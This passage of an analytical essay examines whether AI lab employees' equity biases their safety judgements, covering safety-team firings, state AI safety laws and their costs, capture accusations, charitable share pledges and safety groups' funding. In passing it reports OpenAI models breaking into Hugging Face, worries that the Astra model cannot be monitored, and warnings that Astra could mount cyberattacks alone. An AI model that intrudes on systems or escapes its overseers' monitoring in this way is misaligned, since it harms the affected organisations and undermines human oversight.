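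OpenAI has softened its opposition to safety laws, but not to data-centre bans. Yildirim reports that it is one of the backers of a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will work with local politicians to prevent such bans. OpenAI needs data centres to grow, and there is little sign that the researchers who objected to Leading the Future want to stop it from building them.

In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff, including senior managers, signed a single demand, and a large share sale depended on the result. The 2026 critics were a much smaller group and were arguing against senior managers. No public report describes them as threatening to leave together. They also couldn't expect to make money by winning, unless a reputation for safety helped OpenAI's valuation. This comparison suggests that staff have the most power when their demand also protects their equity, though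 two cases at one company are weak evidence.

Staff influence also has a downside for the company. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI labs oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

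### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the day after The New York Times published its report on Brockman's donation, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people who worked on safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identified them as the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and a programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. All three had recently been posting publicly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

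OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but published no details. In its comments to Forlini, it didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

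The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that staff were worried about whether the company could monitor its new Astra model. They also denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see, and they said current employees were now afraid to speak.

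Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

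OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It again cited an investigation that had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

We can't tell from these statements who is right. A lab needs to control information about unreleased models, and someone who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule. Korbak's account doesn't directly contradict the company's, since OpenAI may have thought he gave METR information that its policies didn't allow him to share. But if he is telling the truth, OpenAI gave him a more specific reason in private than it has given the public.

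In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had by then lost his board seat. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive.

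Even if OpenAI was justified, the firings could make other staff less open with outside auditors. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure she isn't doing it too, so saying less is safest. If she makes a mistake, she could lose her unvested equity as well as her job. California's SB 53 might not protect her, because it doesn't cover reports to outside auditors such as METR.

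The dismissals also show that scarce skills do little to protect an individual employee. All three could probably find work at another lab, which makes losing their jobs easier to bear but didn't stop OpenAI from dismissing them. Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand together. Staff had threatened to resign in support of Altman in 2023, but they made no comparable threat on behalf of the three.

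### Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon

Anthropic's researchers seem to have had some influence on its dispute with the US military. After the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the two sides tried to reach an agreement, and Curi reports that researchers "complicated" Anthropic's efforts.

Curi doesn't say what the researchers did, which terms they objected to, or whether Anthropic would have accepted those terms if they hadn't objected. Anthropic's leaders had publicly defended the company's limits on military use, so the researchers may have agreed with them about the principle and only left them less room to compromise. Dario Amodei could also have found it useful to tell officials that his staff wouldn't accept a weaker agreement, whether or not he wanted one.

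The financial interests of Anthropic's employees are unclear here too. A settlement would have removed a threat to the company's business a few months before its listing, which should have raised the value of their stock. Researchers who made a settlement harder were risking some of that gain. But a deal that drove several of the best researchers to a competitor might have cost shareholders more than the Pentagon's business was worth.

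## Do employees support rules that would cost them money?

Most of the safety laws that lab employees have publicly supported would cost them very little. In New York and Illinois, a large lab that breaks the new rules more than once could face a fine of up to $3 million. If the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, an employee with $4 million in its shares would lose about $8. Her support for such a law is therefore weak evidence that she would accept a serious loss. Rules on legal liability, approval before release and the pace of AI development could cost her far more, and few employees have asked for those outright.

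### What do the laws require?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only very expensive models reach. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before face heavier duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Smaller developers must still publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents.

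| Law | Who has the main duties | Independent audits | Time to report an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Yearly | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers with revenue over $500 million | None | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with revenue over $500 million | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
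| SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Complying costs more than the fines, because a lab needs people to write its safety framework, assess risks and handle reports. But the leading labs already employ such people. Latham & Watkins expects a company ready for the California and New York laws to need only modest changes to comply with the Illinois law until the audits begin.

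SB 1047 would have cost more. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

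The law firm Pillsbury put the fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. OpenAI was worth $86 billion in early 2024, so an employee with $4 million of its equity would have lost about $4,700 from the first fine and $14,000 from the next.

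The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million. That threshold spared small companies, but complying could still have been expensive for large ones.

### What did the labs say before and after the amendments?

In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to change SB 1047, mainly so that the state couldn't penalise a lab before any harm had occurred. Legislators then narrowed the attorney general's powers and replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones. These changes led Anthropic to cautiously approve of the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

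Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it, in response to its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Labs no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

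Another amendment excludes any fall in the value of equity from the $1 billion of damage that can make an incident a catastrophe. If a model's cyberattack reduced the value of companies' shares by $1 billion, including the lab's own, that loss alone wouldn't make the attack a catastrophe under the law.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while most other companies stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*. OpenAI lobbied against it. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to let federal and international frameworks count towards compliance with state law. After Newsom signed the bill, an OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that, if implemented correctly, it would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".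 A year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which is true of its position after the signing but leaves out the lobbying.

New York's RAISE Act originally required audits too, but legislators removed them after industry opposition, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Illinois's SB 315 kept its audit requirement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that certified auditors and agreed safety standards didn't exist yet. Google, Meta and xAI didn't immediately answer press questions about the bill when it passed the Illinois House, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource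 Centre.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills about audits, which regulate auditors more than labs. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

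OpenAI and Anthropic backed both SB 813 and AB 1405, according to MLex (2026). Lehane wrote that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some of the California bills it now supported. Neither bill makes a lab hire an auditor, so supporting them cost the companies little. However, other states may now find it easier to require audits.

### Which rules would cost employees most?

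The table below estimates how each kind of rule would affect an employee with $4 million of shares in a lab worth $1.5 trillion. It uses invented assumptions, including that investors discount future profits at 10% a year. Even if each estimate is wrong by a factor of five, a year's slowdown would still cost the employee far more than an audit.

| Rule | Assumption | Effect on her shares | Position of OpenAI and Anthropic | Position of staff |
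|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | One $3 million fine | Loses $8 | Both support it | Some donated to the laws' authors |
| Independent audits | $20 million a year | Loses about $530 | Both support it | Some say they pushed OpenAI towards it |
| Liability for harm | A 1% chance of paying $150 billion | Loses $4,000 | OpenAI backed a bill with a shield, then disavowed the shield; Anthropic opposed the bill | Some at OpenAI objected to the bill |
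| Licensing before release | All profits arrive a month later | Loses about $32,000 | Both want independent tests before release | Little on record |
| Limits on open-weight models | Fewer cheap competitors | Probably gains | OpenAI opposes such limits | Little on record |
| Mandatory slowdown | All profits arrive a year later | Loses about $360,000 | Both accept a coordinated one in principle | Many want the means to do it; few ask for it now |

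**Frameworks and incident reports** could also raise a careful lab's value. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 turned the labs' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". A lab that already tests its models thoroughly benefits if its competitors can no longer save money by testing less. The main financial danger to shareholders is probably bad news about an incident. If a company must report an incident within 72 hours, investors could learn of it before an employee's lockup ends, whereas a 15-day deadline might give her time to sell, if insider-trading law allowed it.

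**Independent audits** could lower the share price in the same way, since Illinois requires a lab to publish a summary of the findings. But the auditors only check whether the lab has followed the law and its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center points out that some labs make promises too vague to audit, such as saying they "may" consult outside experts. So a lab with a vague framework may pass more easily than one that makes precise promises.

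SB 315 also forbids a lab from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Most of a lab's own safety evaluators would fail that test, because the lab pays them partly in stock. Former employees with vested shares might fail it too, although few outsiders know more about how these companies work.

**Liability** lowers a lab's value by making shareholders pay for harm that now falls on other people. In early 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected labs from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The lab only had to publish a safety plan and not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The law professor Gabriel Weil called this "pretty indefensible" (quoted in Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill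 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although it would have protected Anthropic too.

OpenAI reversed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company didn't support the liability shield, had stayed silent about it, and had backed the bill for other reasons. Transformer noted that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

The OpenAI employees who objected to their company's support for SB 3444 opposed a bill that could have protected the value of their own shares. Their objection is better evidence that employees will go against their financial interests than support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act would be, because the shield in SB 3444 offered shareholders a clear benefit. But it isn't known how many employees objected or how much stock they owned. They may also have thought the bill would damage OpenAI's reputation by more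 than the shield was worth. Anthropic gave up less by opposing the bill than it might seem, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

**Licensing** would stop a lab from selling a model until somebody outside the company approved it. SB 1047 didn't go that far, because it would have let developers judge the risk themselves. ABC News reported in September that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted models independently tested before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes a request for "pre-deployment evaluation gates".

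As with a pause, a delay that applied to only one lab could cost its shareholders much more than the table shows. Shareholders might therefore prefer a licensing system with a fixed timetable to the sudden government orders that have already delayed individual models. Licensing would also make it harder for new companies to compete with the leading labs.

**Limits on open-weight models** would help labs that keep their weights private, since customers couldn't download a cheap substitute. OpenAI should want such limits if it cares only about its share price. But Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", and said most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models, so its interests are mixed.

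SB 1047 would have been particularly difficult for open-weight developers such as Meta, because they would have had to take reasonable care over how other people might modify models they could no longer withdraw. The shutdown requirement, however, covered only models the developer still controlled.

**A mandatory slowdown** would delay the profits that justify a lab's valuation. Labs could save some money on training, and their existing models would take longer to become outdated, so the loss might be smaller than $360,000. It would be larger if companies outside the agreement used the time to catch up.

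Lehane accepted that governments should agree on when development should "slow or stop". In September 2026, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading labs for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up (Capitol Releases, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down. Jacob Coxon called for a pause, but he had no Anthropic equity to lose.

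### Do share prices fall when governments regulate AI?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when Newsom signed SB 53, so nobody could have used share prices to measure directly what the law cost them. Investors in private companies agree on a new price only every few months, and many other events can affect the price in between. Alphabet's shares trade every day, but its other businesses would hide a small effect.

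Economists usually measure a law's effect on share prices with an event study, which compares how much a share moved on the day of the news with an estimate of how much it would have moved if it had followed the market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used a similar method to study Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. They found that shares in Italian companies with more to gain from generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed companies. But these were mostly companies that might use AI, and a ban is much harsher than a duty to publish a safety framework.

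Private valuations are only a crude check on whether rules cost employees money. Anthropic's value rose by more than half between May and November 2026, while Illinois and California passed new laws. Investors evidently didn't expect those laws to ruin the company, but good news about its business could have hidden a moderate cost.

Since November, researchers have been able to study Anthropic's daily share price. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January, it will be a poor test of how investors view regulation, because they have long known about it. Unexpected progress on the FRONTIER Act would be more informative. This federal bill, which representatives from both parties introduced in July, would require audits and transparency from frontier labs but block new state rules on the same subjects. If the bill unexpectedly advanced and Anthropic's shares rose more than those of similar companies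 that day, that would suggest investors expected the bill to help the company overall.

### The case that the labs are capturing their regulators

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has made the best-known accusation. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state rules he said were hurting start-ups. He has since dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News. Sacks may have a conflict of interest too, since venture capitalists make money from the start-ups he wants to protect.

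A lab's warnings about its models can also advertise them. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. That warning could frighten a legislator, but it could also persuade a bank that it needs OpenAI's help to defend its systems. ABC News reported that the labs were issuing warnings just when they needed new capital and were preparing to list their shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that talk of existential risk also distracts from current problems, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

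OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 shows how a new rule could protect a leading lab. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company increased its monitoring and security during training, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It then asked California to require monitoring and stronger security from other large labs too. OpenAI has already paid for these safeguards, so it would lose little from the requirement, while its competitors might have to spend a lot. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, said this could create a "moat" around established firms if the rules eventually reached smaller ones, but that the safeguards might still be necessary.

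The more persuasive version of the charge is that labs support mild laws to avoid harsh ones. Before SB 53 passed, legislators removed its audits, most of its fines and its predecessor's liability rules. Illinois legislators modelled their law on those of California and New York "at the urging of industry lobbyists", according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said states should copy safety frameworks, incident reports and audits from each other, and warned them against "policy creep" beyond these. If every state follows that advice, no state will require more than the labs accept.

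### How good are the replies?

Dario Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups. This largely refutes the claim that the law directly burdens small companies. But a company loses the exemption once its revenue reaches $500 million. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a lab at the threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The law therefore places the largest burden, relative to revenue, on companies that have just become large enough to compete with the leaders, though 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop them.

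Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic donated to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. If the RAISE Act favoured Anthropic over OpenAI, the OpenAI employees were paying to make their own shares less valuable, which is good evidence that they weren't trying to give their employer an advantage over Anthropic. However, a law could help both companies and hurt everyone else. The donations also don't show what OpenAI's lobbyists wanted, since the company and its staff have often disagreed about policy.

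Some employees have called for limits on their own work, which suggests that their fears about AI are more than marketing. Companies can still benefit from sincere warnings. ABC News reported that the labs used Coxon's resignation to publicize their own safety efforts and present themselves as cautious market leaders.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, and trade groups for large technology companies opposed the Illinois audits. This opposition is harder to explain for critics who say safety laws reliably protect the leading companies. It seems more likely that the labs dislike expensive rules, accept cheap ones, and have become more willing to accept them as public pressure has grown. Industry could still shape the law in its own interest, but mostly by weakening it rather than by using it to keep competitors out.

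None of these replies shows how much money employees would give up for safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closest, because he supports binding rules that could slow every lab and presumably owns a lot of stock. But very rich people can afford to lose more. A co-founder with $20 billion in shares could lose 9% of them and still have more than $18 billion. A new employee who was counting on a $400,000 grant to buy a house might find it harder to accept losing $36,000.

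## Does giving away or refusing shares remove the conflict of interest?

An employee who pledges half of her $4 million in stock to charity has less to lose from a strict rule, and one who refuses shares when she joins has none to lose. Anthropic encourages pledges by adding up to three shares of its own for every share an employee pledges, and about half of its staff take part. But with a matched pledge, a higher share price means more money for the employee's favourite causes, so she may want the price to rise as much as she did before.

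### What have Anthropic's founders and staff promised?

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. The company's S-1 has a slightly narrower promise of "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The difference is small for people whose fortunes are nearly all Anthropic stock. At the offer price, the pledge is worth about $112 billion.

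The founders can legally change their minds about their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. There is also some historical reason to doubt that they will follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, knows of few technology executives who have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

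Staff pledges are firmer. An employee commits part of her equity to charity, often through a donor-advised fund. She can't take back the assets she puts in the fund, but she can later recommend grants from it. Anthropic then adds its match, which Pollard says it pays in non-voting Class N stock.

According to one employee in an online discussion, Anthropic matches pledges from relatively early staff at three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of their equity, and pledges from later staff at one for one, on up to a quarter. Canelakes found the same two rates in plan documents filed with the S-1. The limits come from the employee's account, though Anthropic's 2022 job advertisements also offered the 3:1 match on up to half of a grant. The lower rate seems to apply to people who joined in 2025 or later.

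TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share, an average of $2.30 for every dollar pledged. If every pledge is matched at either three to one or one to one, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must get the higher rate.

| Promise | Size | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 80% of each founder's Anthropic equity | No |
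| Staff pledge | Matched on up to a half or a quarter of an employee's equity | At least one employee says theirs is legally binding |
| Gift to a donor-advised fund | Whatever the employee transfers | Yes, but the law sets no deadline for passing it on |
| Anthropic's match | Three shares or one for each share pledged | Anthropic has set formal terms in a company plan |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund |

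If all these promises are kept, charitable causes will own about a sixth of Anthropic. Little of that money has been transferred so far. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a donor-advised fund could then hold the donated shares for years.

A pledge also reduces the money an employee can give to election campaigns. The employee who described the match had pledged half of their equity to 501(c)(3) charities, which US tax law bars from supporting candidates. The employee later thought the pledge might have been a mistake, because political donations could do more good than the match and the tax savings. A colleague who hasn't pledged her shares can sell them and give the proceeds to a super PAC.

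Charitable gifts can still help a donor's company politically. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Anthropic is in a dispute with the Pentagon, so a gift to one of the president's favoured programmes could also help the company, whatever the donor intends.

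It isn't clear whether OpenAI matches its employees' donations. The largest charitable stake in OpenAI belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation's equity and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held. So the foundation could also lose billions for its charitable work if it made a decision about OpenAI that investors disliked. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by choosing trustees who own no stock.

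### How does a matched pledge change an employee's incentives?

Suppose an early Anthropic employee with $4 million in shares pledges half and keeps the other $2 million. The 3:1 match adds $6 million to the $2 million she pledged, so her causes will receive $8 million. If a new rule cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000 and her causes lose $400,000.

| What she does with $4 million of shares | Her loss from a 5% fall | Her causes' loss |
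|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $200,000 | None |
| Pledges half, with a 3:1 match | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Pledges a quarter, with a 1:1 match | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Pledges half, and the fund sells its shares before the fall | $100,000 | None |
| Refused the shares when she joined | None | None |

The pledge halved her private stake, but the stock she cares about rose from $4 million to $10 million. Whether she now has more reason to protect the share price depends on how much she values the causes. If the price falls 5%, she loses $100,000 less than she would have without the pledge, but the causes lose $400,000. If she would give up more than 25 cents of her own money for each extra dollar the causes receive, she has more reason to protect the price than before.

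Making a matched pledge probably gives most employees who do so a stronger interest in a higher share price. An employee who gives up $2 million so that charity receives $8 million probably values each dollar to charity at more than 25 cents. Above that same value, she gains more from a rise in the share price after pledging than she would have before. With a 1:1 match, both thresholds are 50 cents. Tax savings weaken this result because they make the pledge cheaper and could attract people who care less about charity.

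A pledge doesn't necessarily make bias worse. The prospect of losing the money for a house probably affects an employee's thinking more than the prospect of a charity receiving a smaller grant, even if she would say that the grant matters more. But the charitable stake has its own danger, because the biased reasoning that Kunda describes needs a respectable justification, and "this release will pay for malaria nets" is more respectable than "this release will pay for my house".

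Defining a conflict of interest as a private stake doesn't quite cover money that an employee will never spend on herself. But she still owes her judgement of whether a model is safe to the people it might harm, and they may not share her causes. Woo notes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism and its interest in causes that other donors overlook. If an AI model empties someone's bank account, donating the lab's profits to shrimp welfare is unlikely to make that person feel better.

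Planning to donate can also lead employees to hold more stock. The employee who described the match said that many colleagues had used cash from earlier share sales to exercise more options, because this could greatly increase what they could later give. That may be sensible tax planning, but it exposes money they had already cashed out to a fall in the share price.

A founder with $20 billion in shares who kept the promise to give away 80% would still have $4 billion, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost that founder $200 million. Founders can also keep some control after giving away most of their shares. Sataua reports that a founder keeps a say over the special Class F share while holding at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing, which would be about $400 million worth for the founder in this example. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest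 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's equity

If a pledge leaves so much dependent on the share price, people in safety roles could refuse equity. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, faced this choice in late 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In a post about the move, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race. He planned to accept Anthropic equity and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if the equity lost its value.

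A commenter asked why he felt able to take it. The commenter argued that someone who judges whether Claude is fit for release should, as a basic precaution, make sure they won't lose a fortune if the answer is no. Ideally, the commenter added, such people would also sell their shares in other AI companies. The commenter admitted this was hard when AI makes up so much of the stock market, and thought it less urgent because employees have far more influence over their own company's value.

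Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias his judgement, making him think a model was safer than it was, and could also give him a direct reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He added that this applied most to a company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence.

He accepted the shares anyway because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted the money partly to donate, and he was open about also wanting it for security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He pointed out that a person paid only in cash might also keep quiet to protect a salary. He planned to accept for now, discuss it with colleagues and friends, and give up the equity later if his role or the situation changed.

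Under that plan, the equity could bias his later judgement of when to give it up, and each year of vesting would make giving it up more expensive. It would be safer to decide in advance which events would trigger a sale, such as gaining a vote on whether to release a model, and to tell someone outside the company.

An Anthropic colleague who also had equity then defended taking it, saying it had almost no effect on their decisions. They couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. They said that pledging half of the shares had been an easy decision, and that someone who cared a lot about the money would have worked harder to reduce their taxes than they had. They thought friends and colleagues distorted their views far more, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as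 much as the equity.

Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is weak evidence that it doesn't influence them. The colleague agreed that this was a real risk, said that outsiders were entitled to disbelieve them, and pointed to their other reasons.

The reply is right about introspection, since the people in Kunda's review didn't notice their bias either. The colleague's behaviour is better evidence than their memory, because somebody who gives away half of a fortune and neglects their taxes probably isn't very attached to money. But this is one person's description of themselves, and employees who feel torn about their shares are less likely to discuss them in public. Another commenter said that even if colleagues and neighbours are a bigger source of bias, that is a reason to deal with both. Refusing shares is also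 much easier than replacing one's friends.

The colleague argued that refusing shares wouldn't remove the charitable motive, because other employees hold far more stock and plan to support similar causes. Even with no equity, the colleague said, they would have had about 99% of their charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. For example, if the pledges and matches are worth $76 billion, a 5% fall in the share price costs charity $3.8 billion, of which only $400,000 comes from an employee whose own pledge is worth $8 million. Someone who cares how much money malaria research receives, and not who gives it, therefore has nearly the same reason to protect the share price whether or not she owns shares.

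If this is correct, refusing equity removes the private stake and leaves almost all of the charitable one. The charitable motive would then also apply to people outside the company who hope the money will reach a cause they work on.

Commenters also disagreed about whether refusing equity makes a person more convincing. One thought a warning from an employee with shares might be more credible. Another expected this to work only inside the company, where the employee could tell colleagues that a delay would cost her money too. Outsiders can't easily tell what helps the company, and many already believe that labs talk about extinction because it is good for business. The second view seems right, and it suggests that refusing equity is most useful for people who speak to the public or to governments.

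### Do safety groups have a stake in Anthropic's share price?

Many non-profits are preparing for the money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investments this year to build a supply chain that can provide many more of the mobile phones its recipients need. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". These groups work on poverty, but they show that non-profits can change their plans long before expected donations arrive.

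AI safety groups have an additional problem, because the donors' employer is one of the companies they are supposed to judge. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one commenter estimated that people sympathetic to the movement might own $5 billion to $30 billion or more of Anthropic stock. Another warned that this could lead safety groups to go easy on Anthropic, be harsher on OpenAI, or adjust their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. A group might hold back criticism even if its donors would welcome it, since it can't be sure of that beforehand. OpenAI would also have good reason to point out the connection whenever such a group criticised it.

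Suppose a safety group spends $10 million a year and expects $4 million of it to come from pledged Anthropic shares. If it wins a rule that cuts Anthropic's value by 5%, it loses $200,000. If its campaign offends the donors and they stop giving, it loses the full $4 million. The group therefore has much more reason to worry about its donors' opinions than about the share price.

But those opinions may not favour the company. The largest known political donors at Anthropic support groups that want stricter rules, and two of its senior safety researchers publicly backed Jacob Coxon when he resigned with a warning about the whole industry. Donors like these might be glad to fund a critic of their employer. Their response to a group that called for Anthropic to shut down would probably show how willing they are.

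There is little evidence that safety groups have softened their criticism. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics still come from the same circles as its donors. Nate Soares, whose institute depends on donations, objected to the wording of "Pacing the Frontier" although more than 500 Anthropic employees had signed it. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its S-1, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. But both were already outspoken. Softening would be hard to detect because it would take the form of reports that nobody published, and most of the money hasn't yet had time to influence anyone.

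Public First Action's financial dependence on Anthropic is easier to document than any softening of its positions. Anthropic provided about a quarter of the money the group had raised by the end of June, and gave it more in July. This doesn't show that the group changed its positions to please Anthropic, which could have chosen a group it already agreed with. But a proposal from Public First Action that suited Anthropic would deserve a closer look.

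Effective altruists lost a major donor when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that the movement has since learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. Depending on a hundred Anthropic employees is safer than depending on one billionaire, since they won't all change their minds at once. But a charity they fund is still exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price. In the first three trading days, the estimated value of the company's and its employees' charitable commitments fell by $12 billion.

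Researchers could check whether donations soften safety groups' stance on Anthropic by comparing how the groups treat Anthropic and OpenAI before and after the first large grants in 2027. If groups with many Anthropic donors become milder towards Anthropic but not OpenAI, while similar groups without such donors show no such change, the money is a likely reason. The comparison would have to allow for donors choosing groups that already liked Anthropic.

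### Which remedies would work?

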